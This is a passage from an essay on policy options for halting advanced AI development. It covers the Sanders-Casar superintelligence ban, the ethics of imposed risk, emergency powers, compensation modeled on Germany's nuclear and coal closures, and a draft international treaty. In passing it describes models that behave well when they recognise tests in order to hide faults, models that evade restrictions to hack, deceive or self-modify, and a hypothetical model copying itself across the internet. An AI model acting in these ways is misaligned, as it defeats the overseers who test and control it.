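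This doesn't justify refusing small steps. Without any reforms, the same risk would reach about 5 per cent after four years. Anyone who rejects modest laws in favour of waiting for a comprehensive one therefore needs good evidence that the modest laws would prevent the comprehensive one from passing. The leaked bill provided such evidence because it would have displaced other rules. The accord doesn't displace any, so the case against it depends on the weaker claim that it makes Congress complacent.

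Popper's argument also assumes that people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Governments can repeal a bad rule, but nobody can recall a model once copies of it are spreading across the internet, and nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Gradualism therefore works best if disasters come with warnings, as some have so far. The summer's break-ins did limited damage and within months had prompted both the EU's inquiries and the accord's language about hacking, which a gradualist can fairly cite as the system working. The next serious failure might also be small, but models that recognise tests and behave well during them could hide a fault until it is too late to correct.

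Small steps usually need less coercion than large ones, and the companies that have to follow them often agree to them. But most of the people who bear the remaining risk haven't agreed to it, so a government that chooses small steps should decide in advance when it will check whether they are enough, and what it will do if they are not. The accord sets a date for hiring auditors but no date for checking whether its own steps are enough.

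## Stopping by national law: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The European and American measures leave developers free to keep building more capable systems, which some members of Congress want to stop. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligence in the United States and pause other advanced AI development while a new government department writes safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, whether or not the bill succeeds.

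### What the bill would do

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's outline from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that merely match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The change matters because chatbots already on sale arguably match people that broadly.

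The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions hacking into computers as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

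The separate pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the figure the EU uses to identify the models that face its strictest rules. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

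Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases, and the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

The bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats have since won both houses, but a president who opposes the bill could still veto it.

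Casar now also wants a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win some Republican votes. A day before the post, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Representative Ro Khanna has also planned a bill that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

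### The argument for coercion

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, was calling for prohibition before the bill existed. Miotti (2025) claims in *The AI Ban We Need* that no one knows how to control AIs vastly more competent than any human. Many experts expect such systems within five years, and leading scientists warn that they could cause human extinction. He concludes from this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building them. He also thinks governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). This directly challenges gradualists, who rely on small disasters to learn what to fix.

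Danger alone doesn't establish that the state may send people to prison. The moral argument for a ban needs these premises:

1. Developers of superintelligence expose other people to a risk of death without their agreement.
2. The state may use force to stop people from seriously harming others.
3. It may do so even if nobody knows how large the risk is.

The premise about the state's power is the least controversial. John Stuart Mill, who wanted the state to leave people alone in most things, held in *On Liberty* (1859) that it may coerce them to prevent harm to others. *Reason* magazine objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but many uncontroversial laws do the same. Drunk driving is a crime even when nobody is hurt, and private individuals may not keep nerve gas, however carefully they store it.

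Uncertainty about the size of the risk weakens the argument less than people often suppose, and it does not justify acting as if the risk were zero. Suppose one expert tells a legislator that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, another says it is one in ten, and the legislator has no idea which to believe. Giving each view equal weight produces a figure of about 5 per cent, which is half the higher estimate and fifty times the lower one.

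There is reason to prefer measures that people can undo, and a ban may have large and uncertain downsides. A "permanent" ban would be less final than it sounds, because any later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. It would still be harder to end than a pause with an expiry date, because one chamber or the president could block the repeal.

### What separates AI from driving

Every activity imposes some risk. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one in 8,500 of the population, and many of them never specifically agreed to that risk. If exposing others to a risk of death without their consent were always wrong, it would be wrong to drive to work.

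One difference is the size of the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a risk imposed on members of the public for society's benefit should not exceed a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. If superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next decade, each person's risk is about one in 1,000 per year, ten times that limit. The risk would stay within the limit only if the chance of extinction over the decade were below about 0.1 per cent, and few of the people building these systems claim it is that low.

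AI also distributes risk and benefit differently from driving. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people who face danger from cars also travel in them, or at least eat food that arrives by lorry. AI could qualify if its benefits were widely shared, but nobody has guaranteed a villager in Azerbaijan any share in them.

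Road deaths are also mostly independent of one another, so insurers can predict roughly how many there will be and compensate the victims' families. Governments can study the crashes and improve the roads. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to compensate or to learn from it. Aviation is a closer comparison because a single failure can kill hundreds, which is partly why a new airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. This comparison therefore supports compulsory approval more clearly than it supports a ban.

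### Three ways to judge an imposed risk

The simplest way to judge a risk is to multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefit. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The benefits could be enormous too, as Bostrom's timing model shows for medicine. An expected-harm theorist therefore supports a stop only while it lowers the risk enough to justify the wait. On this view, the pause is easier to defend than the permanent ban, unless superintelligence can never be made safe or other kinds of AI could provide most of the benefits.

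Rights theorists hold that each person has a right not to be killed, and they have to explain how that right extends to a chance of death. Robert Nozick examined this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A right against every risk would forbid almost everything. But if people have a right only against actual harm, someone who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger does nothing wrong if it doesn't go off. Most rights theorists settle on a threshold above which nobody may impose a risk without consent or some special justification, though they disagree about where it lies. A 1 per cent chance of death would exceed any plausible threshold, while one in a billion would probably not.

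Nozick also held that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. He limited this to cases where the activity is generally done and important in people's lives, such as driving, and where a ban would seriously disadvantage someone. Training a superintelligence isn't that kind of activity, though this doesn't settle what a ban's supporters owe to investors and workers.

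Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), considers each person's objection separately instead of adding them up. This is often taken to favour the victims of imposed risk, though the result is less clear for AI.

Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 2 per cent. A child with 70 years left to live would lose seven expected years from a launch now, but only 1.2 from a launch in ten years, when she would have 60 years left. Launching now would therefore lose her 5.8 more expected years than waiting. A patient with one year to live, who would live for 20 if a launch succeeded, has 18 expected years if the launch happens now, so he would lose 17 by waiting.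 Measured in years, his objection to waiting is almost three times as large as her objection to launching now.

Yet hardly anyone would accept a principle based on that comparison. The patient would have no right to a cure that required an operation with an 8 per cent chance of killing a neighbour's child, however many years he stood to gain. Contractualists can explain this by giving more weight to an objection to being endangered than to an objection to not being rescued. But on that explanation, much of the case against developers depends on distinguishing between harming people and failing to help them, a distinction that expected-harm theorists reject.

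Under all three approaches, a launch is wrong if it carries a high risk and could safely wait. The approaches differ when waiting would achieve little. An expected-harm theorist would allow such a launch, while a rights theorist would still forbid it if the risk is above the threshold. Members of Congress can vote for the ban without agreeing on which approach is right, but those who think like the expected-harm theorist need evidence that a ban would lower the risk.

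### Definitions that catch existing systems

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, they said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden precursor traits, so if the sponsors' description is right, companies could not legally possess their current leading models. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, but the ban on precursor traits covers much more and could leave the new department with few frontier systems to license.

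The deception trait has a similar problem. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train small models to deceive, to study how deception arises and how to detect it. Without an exemption, the bill would criminalize this research, even though it addresses a danger the bill is meant to prevent.

Vague wording is especially unfair in a criminal law, because people need to be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who never suspected that a model would have a forbidden trait would have a defence. But most developers now know that they often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who trains a large model is ignoring a known risk of producing one of the six traits. Twenty years in prison would be proportionate for someone who deliberately built a machine able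 to destroy humanity, but grossly excessive for an engineer whose model turned out to be better at lying than expected.

Supporters can reply that Congress routinely fixes a bill's definitions in committee. It could replace the traits with published tests, reserve prison for people who knowingly break the law, and give companies time to comply. These changes would address the unfairness but only part of the vagueness, because a test can miss an ability.

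Casar's skinny bill would drop most of the list but keep recursive self-improvement, the trait that is hardest to define. The current bill uses the phrase only once and does not define it. AI has long helped researchers write code, and there is no obvious point at which a helpful tool becomes an automated laboratory. Amodei's proposed speed limit avoids some of this difficulty because an inspector can check a waiting period more easily than a capability.

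The computing threshold is clear by comparison, but it is only a rough measure of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take fewer than 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years. A fixed limit would miss a growing number of dangerous systems while still covering large harmless ones.

### Freedom of research and speech

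A ban on developing and funding a kind of software restricts scientific inquiry, and in the United States it may also restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court added that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate if its reasons are strong enough and the restriction is not aimed at the ideas.

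That distinction is also a sensible guide to the ethics. A scientist's freedom to ask a question has never included the freedom to run whatever experiment might answer it. Doctors may not test drugs on patients who haven't agreed, and biologists may not keep smallpox in an ordinary laboratory. Training a model on thousands of chips is more like running an experiment than expressing an opinion. Publishing a paper about how to do it is much closer to speech, and a law that punished publication would need a far stronger defence. The bill's ban on funding and possession falls between the two, so Congress should say plainly that theory, criticism and small-scale research remain legal.

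### "Pause to do what?"

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, asks supporters of a pause, "pause to do what?" A delay that changes nothing else only postpones the danger, and people go without AI's benefits in the meantime.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development spread over many years instead of one, "maybe a decade or so". Amodei proposes a more specific use for the time. He wants researchers to study the deceptive and unruly models that now exist.

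The bill fits neither answer well. Its pause ends when a department has staff and rules, which could happen without any progress in controlling AI. It could also last longer for reasons unrelated to safety. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013, because opponents wanted to weaken the agency first. Under this bill, the delay might instead come from people who want no advanced AI at all, who could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. If the ban on precursor traits applied to existing models, researchers would also lose the systems that Amodei wants them to study.

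Patel's question has less force against the permanent ban, because someone who wants superintelligence never to exist is not waiting for anything. But a permanent ban is much harder to defend than a pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

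Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to banning superintelligence until it is proved safe, asking how anyone could prove that without building it first. As Marketing AI Institute summarises his argument, the ban would require an officially approved place to build superintelligence, run by the governments that already control armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He is right that a demand for proof could produce a monopoly. But regulators rarely demand proof, and evidence from weaker systems could justify a small further step without a finished superintelligence to test. A pause with a fixed end date, which Congress would have to vote to extend, would at least make legislators look at that evidence.

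### Development moving abroad

The most serious practical objection to a national ban is that it applies in only one country. Companies could move their researchers and chips abroad, or foreign rivals could overtake them. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Suppose an American system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a foreign developer would build a similar one a year later with a 12 per cent risk. Banning the American system would then delay the danger by a year but raise it by two percentage points. The year might still be worth having if researchers can use it to find ways to reduce the foreign system's risk, but only if the foreign developer adopts them.

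There are three replies to this objection. First, foreign developers learn from American models and sometimes copy them, so they would probably slow down if the leading American developers stopped. Second, the bill instructs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Third, a government that allows superintelligence to be developed at home has little standing to ask others to give it up. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute in London, makes this last argument for Britain and proposes that the country ban superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition.

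This argument is more persuasive for Britain than for the United States. Britain loses little by going first because it is not in the lead, while the United States would give up an advantage it could use in bargaining. Miotti would answer that there is no advantage in leading a race to something nobody can control, and he points to the ozone layer, which recovered after countries acted together. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with others that worked nearly as well. Superintelligence may have no such substitute, and a government that thinks it can control the technology will see a large prize in building it first. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

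Congress could reduce the problem with a conditional law. Several American states have passed laws to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. A ban could similarly take full effect once named countries adopt comparable rules, with milder limits until then. This would give up some safety if the others never act, but unlike an unconditional ban, it would show them exactly what they could gain by agreeing.

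### A statute or an emergency order

In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). His speech has no legal effect, but a president who declares a national emergency can use powers that an ordinary executive order does not provide. If the danger is as urgent as Sanders believes, it is fair to ask why anyone should wait for a statute.

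Emergency powers exist so that officials can act before a slow legislature votes, such as by closing roads and taking over buildings when a flood breaks a dam. Constitutions that grant such powers usually require a public declaration of the threat, limit how long the powers last, and let a legislature or court review their use. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, emergency regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

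American law is looser. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Both houses passed one in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed it.

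A president who stopped AI training by decree might also lose in court. In 1952 Harry Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress, which had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided against it. Similarly, if Congress debated an AI ban and rejected it, a president who imposed one anyway would be overruling Congress, however great the danger, rather than acting because Congress could not meet in time.

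Issuing an order quickly makes it less legitimate, even when it is legal. The people affected get no hearing, and the evidence may be secret. One person's estimate of the risk replaces the debate a legislature is supposed to have. People who think the risk is small will see the order as an abuse, and they may be right to fear that a power used against AI companies will later be used for some other purpose.

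An emergency order is easier to justify when the danger is immediate and specific. If a model were copying itself across the internet, an official should be able to shut down the data centres running it the same day. Congress should pass a statute to address a risk that has been growing for years and that it has had time to discuss. The statute can still provide for sudden danger by letting a regulator halt a training run for, say, fourteen days and requiring a court to approve any extension.

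In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the law scholar Jon Truby recommends this kind of preparation at the international level, through a framework backed by the United Nations with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. Agreeing on the triggers in advance lets officials act fast on a decision that others have already debated, which removes much of the conflict between speed and legitimacy.

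### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent say AI is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) finds this in all five surveys it compares.

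These majorities undermine any claim that the American public has accepted the risk, and they give legislators a good democratic reason to act. But the questions were about how fast AI is moving and how worried people are, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want compulsory testing or a shorter pause instead of a ban. The pollsters also didn't ask whether people would support a ban even if it delayed a cure for a sick relative or if China kept developing AI, and support for a general aim often falls once people hear the drawbacks.

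Even a clear majority for the bill would authorise only some of its provisions. Voters can decide, through their representatives, how much risk their country should run for the sake of progress, but they cannot make it fair to imprison someone under a law that nobody could understand in advance. An American majority also has no authority over people abroad, who would share both the extra safety and the delay. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

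## Compensating those who lose: Germany's nuclear and coal closures

If a law halted AI development, people would lose money and jobs that they had a legal right to pursue when they made their plans. Democracies have imposed similar losses before. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations and is closing its coal-fired ones. It compensated the nuclear companies because a court required it to, and the coal companies because it wanted their agreement.

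### The nuclear closure

In 2002 German law capped the electricity that each nuclear plant could still produce. Operators could transfer unused allowances to newer plants, and the law set no closing date. In December 2010 a new government, which saw nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy, raised the allowances enough to keep the plants running for 12 more years on average. Three months later, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. By the end of July 2011 parliament had cancelled the extra years and fixed a closing date for every plant. The last reactors shut in April 2023.

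Several operators challenged the law, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The court held that the law did not expropriate the companies, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired their property. Parliament had only limited how they could use it, and it has wide freedom to do so when property affects other people as much as a nuclear plant does. Parliament could also cancel the 12-year extension without paying for the lost output, because the extension was a political decision that the companies had done nothing to earn.

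The court made two exceptions. The first was for the 2002 allowances that two companies could not use up before the new dates. Those allowances were themselves compensation for the loss of an unlimited right to run the plants. The second was for investments that operators made between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Parliament had to offer some settlement for these too, because the law had encouraged operators to invest during those three months.

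The court allowed parliament to give weight to the Fukushima accident even though it revealed no new danger in German reactors and only made the public more aware of an existing risk. By the same reasoning, a legislature could respond to an AI incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face even if researchers had predicted everything that happened.

The court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that parliament's first attempt to correct the law had never taken effect. In 2021 the government settled with four utilities for about €2.43 billion. Clean Energy Wire reports that Vattenfall was to receive €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was compensation for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce. In return, according to Nuclear Engineering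 International, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case that the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought against Germany.

### The coal closure

For coal, the government negotiated first, appointing a commission in 2018 with 28 voting members from energy companies, other industries, trade unions, mining regions, environmental groups and science. Clean Energy Wire's *German commission proposes coal exit by 2038* reports that 27 of them voted for the plan. The only vote against came from the representative of villages in the path of expanding mines in Lusatia, in eastern Germany.

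Parliament adopted the 2038 date in 2020 and set aside €40 billion to help the coal regions build other industries. Workers aged 58 or over could retire early, with payments to make up for smaller pensions. World Resources Institute's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* counts 32,800 people who worked directly in coal in 2018. The regional money equals about €1.2 million per worker, though most of it is also meant to help other residents.

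The two main producers of lignite, or brown coal, are to receive up to €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes two stages of the LEAG payment. The first covers the extra costs of closing early, such as supporting employees and dealing with the old mines. The second covers lost profits, which officials will calculate by a formula when each plant closes. This is a sensible precaution, because a plant that would have been losing money by then has few profits to replace.

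Environmental groups thought the payments too generous and the closing date almost a decade too late. They have a point about the payments, since many coal plants are closing anyway for market reasons. *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* (Collins and Wettengel, 2026) reports that enough plants have left the market voluntarily to take Germany below the capacity it permits for 2029, though earlier auctions paid some owners to close. But the European Commission approved the payment to RWE, which it found to be smaller than the profits RWE would give up (DW, *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*, 2023).

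The compensation has not made the timetable certain either. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop using coal in the Rhineland by 2030, but the gas plants meant to provide backup may not be ready until 2031. Amelang (2026), in *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland*, reports that the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia will no longer vouch for the 2030 date.

### Why compensation can encourage bad investments

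The American legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow thinks governments should usually not compensate people for such losses. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argues that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares compensation to flood relief. If the government pays for every flooded building, people will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the benefits of building there while taxpayers cover the damage. Likewise, an investor who expects compensation if a product is banned has less reason to consider whether it is dangerous.

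Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. It has a 70 per cent chance of bringing in $130 million and a 30 per cent chance of being worth only $20 million because of a halt. Its expected value is $97 million, so nobody should build it. If the government promises to refund the $80 million that a halt would destroy, the expected value to the investor rises to $121 million, and the investor builds it.

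Kaplow adds that investors can protect themselves by spreading their money across different investments or buying insurance. When a government discovers that a product has been harmful all along, he would even consider making the producer pay for past harm, so that other companies look for dangers early.

The argument assumes that the reform is a good one, as Kaplow says plainly. If a government bans something harmless, compensation limits the damage. The assumption is awkward for AI because people who think the risk is negligible will see an uncompensated halt as theft. Kaplow also accepts that a duty to compensate can restrain a majority that wants to plunder a minority.

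### Relying on the law as it stands

The main rival view appeals to legitimate expectations, meaning reliance on existing rules that gives a person some claim to protection when the rules change. A miner who took out a mortgage on a home near the pit was not reckless, and people could hardly plan their lives if they had to treat every law as temporary.

Kaplow finds this circular. Whether people can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments normally pay it, so their expectations can't determine what governments should do.

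A narrower version avoids this circularity. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* starts from the principle that one should not harm others by wrongfully causing false expectations. The wrong is then misleading people, which a government can do whether or not it usually pays compensation. This fits the German ruling well. Parliament had told the operators to plan for 12 more years and then changed its mind within the same term, so it owed something to those who had acted on its word, but not to a company that had merely assumed the law would stay the same.

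Fergus Green, a political theorist, does not rely on legitimate expectations at all, as the title of Green (2020), *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, indicates. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) criticises existing theories for tending towards extremes, either protecting people from the whole loss or leaving them to bear it all. He instead weighs reasons of wellbeing and fairness, each of which can count strongly or weakly for or against protecting someone. The usual result is a policy that gives people the time and abilities they need to adapt.

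On this approach, a 59-year-old miner has a good claim to a pension and a 30-year-old miner to retraining, while a utility's shareholders can claim little beyond fair notice. Germany's spending partly matches this, since the coal regions get about nine times as much as RWE and LEAG. The payments to the two companies are easier to defend as the price of a quick agreement than as something Germany owed them.

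### Britain's payment to slave owners

Paying the people who lose from a reform can secure it even when they are not owed the money. In 1833 Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and granted slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending and roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people they held. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The Treasury borrowed most of the money and only finished repaying it in 2015, so descendants of enslaved people helped to pay the debt.

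The slave owners had no claim to compensation, because nobody can justly own another person. They had relied heavily on the law, and the state had protected their ownership for generations and taxed the sugar that enslaved people produced. If official encouragement were enough to create a claim, theirs would have been among the strongest in history.

Defenders of the payment can say that abolition might not have passed without it, and that every year of delay meant another year of slavery. This is a serious argument for paying a ransom, but it doesn't explain why Parliament paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

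AI developers run legal businesses that many people value, and whether they wrong anyone depends on a disputed risk, so their case differs from that of slave owners. But a legislature that closed those businesses would still have to distinguish the people it owes compensation from those whose opposition it wants to buy off. Kaplow warns that politics tends to compensate influential losers, whether the reform is good or bad. Lusatia's villagers had little influence, with one of the 28 votes on Germany's coal commission. Kaplow also warns that the prospect of compensation encourages industries to lobby for privileges in the first place.

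### Who would lose from a halt in frontier AI

The size of the losses depends on what a halt covers. Companies would keep much of their present income if they could still sell their existing models, but they would lose it if the law banned possessing those models, as the Sanders-Casar bill might.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that a November filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company is counting on growth that a halt could prevent. However, the $895 billion does not measure the total loss. If Anthropic had to pay for computing it could not use, its shareholders would lose first, and the loss would pass to its suppliers if it could not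 pay.

Founders and investors have the weakest claim to compensation. Several founders have warned for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and investors bought shares in Anthropic's public offering on 19 November, two months after members of Congress introduced a bill to stop development. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Much of that value reflects hopes for systems that a halt would forbid. Compensating shareholders at the market price would therefore pay them for losing the chance to do what lawmakers had just judged too dangerous.

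Investors would have a better case if a government had asked for a particular data centre and then made it useless a few months later. They should also get full value if the government took over their data centres for its own project, since that would be expropriation even under the German court's definition. Foreign owners may have extra ways to sue, as Vattenfall did.

**Employees** need different amounts of help. A well-paid researcher who could find work in other industries needs little more than notice, and could perhaps move into safety work. A data-centre technician with a family and no savings has a stronger claim to wages and retraining.

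**Pension savers** often own AI shares through funds that somebody else chose. Spreading the risk, as Kaplow advises, protects them less when AI makes up a large part of the market. A fund with a fifth of its money in AI companies loses a tenth of its value if their shares halve. Still, chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026 without any halt, and governments do not refund losses like that. Compensating shareholders would also be an expensive way to help pensioners, because the richest tenth of Americans own more than four-fifths of household-owned shares. Raising public pensions for people close to retirement would cost much less.

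Chip and power suppliers can sell some of their output to other customers. The greater worry is that electricity companies will have built power stations and lines for data centres that never open, and will recover the cost from households. Germany's coal commission guarded against this by insisting that compensation come from the state budget rather than a charge on electricity.

Data-centre towns resemble Lusatia, except that a finished data centre employs few people. They would need help with lost tax revenue and debts for new roads and water pipes more than with mass unemployment.

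**Users** would keep the products they have but miss later improvements. For sick people, these could include a cure, so their loss would be the most serious of any group's and the hardest to prove.

Poor countries would also lose future benefits, and they have the least say in the decision. They hold few shares and no contracts, so they have no claim to compensation under theories based on investment or reliance. If compensation is based on wellbeing, they have a better claim than most shareholders. The obvious remedy is to pay for some of what they hoped AI would bring, such as vaccines and teachers, instead of trying to calculate what they lost.

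Germany also compensated owners and workers with time. LEAG's last plants can run until 2038, 18 years after parliament passed the law. A halt in AI can't offer similar extra years, because they are what its supporters fear. More of the help therefore has to come as money or as permission to keep selling existing models, which could be very valuable if nobody else may release a better one. Kaplow insists that governments consider the gains from a reform as well as the losses, and a levy on these protected sales could fund part of the compensation.

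### Full, partial and no compensation

Suppose a halt costs people in one country $1 trillion, and the country has 250 million people in 100 million households. The figures below are invented, and are in billions of dollars except in the last row.

| | Loss | Full compensation | Partial compensation | No compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pension savers | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
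| Chip and power suppliers | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Employees | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Data-centre towns | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Aid to poor countries | not counted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total that taxpayers pay** | | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |
| **Average cost per household** | | $10,000 | $2,500 | $0 |

Full compensation costs the average household $10,000, including households that never wanted AI, and 60 per cent of the money goes to founders and investors. With no compensation, the technician and the town bear their losses alone. The partial plan protects both and leaves $780 billion of losses with investors, suppliers and better-off savers. It is the fairest of the three, and Green's theory supports a similar plan.

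Full compensation could still be worth paying if a halt would not pass without it. Jones's estimates of safety spending value a life at $10 million. At that value, lowering the risk of death for 250 million people by 0.04 percentage points is worth $1 trillion, the cost of full compensation. Anyone who thinks a halt would remove a 1 per cent risk of death should therefore be willing to pay 25 times that much. But by the test of necessity they should first find out whether the $250 billion plan would pass, since the other $750 billion would mostly be ransom. Full compensation would also lead investors in the next dangerous technology to expect the same.

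Congress could reduce what it eventually pays in compensation by announcing now that it will not cover frontier AI investments made after a certain date. Investors would then have to plan for a possible halt, as Kaplow wants, and could not complain later that the government had misled them. It would be hard to convince them, though, because governments that promise not to rescue people who build on flood plains often rescue them anyway.

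## Stopping by treaty: the proposed agreement against premature superintelligence

A country that halts its own AI development and compensates the people who lose by it is still affected by the AI that other countries build. A treaty could bind those countries too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, drafted the articles of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it. Scher and colleagues admit that neither country is worried enough to sign, and offer the text as a goal to work towards.

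### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at a tenth of the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so nobody could legally train a comparable model from scratch. Developers could keep existing models but could not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train them further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

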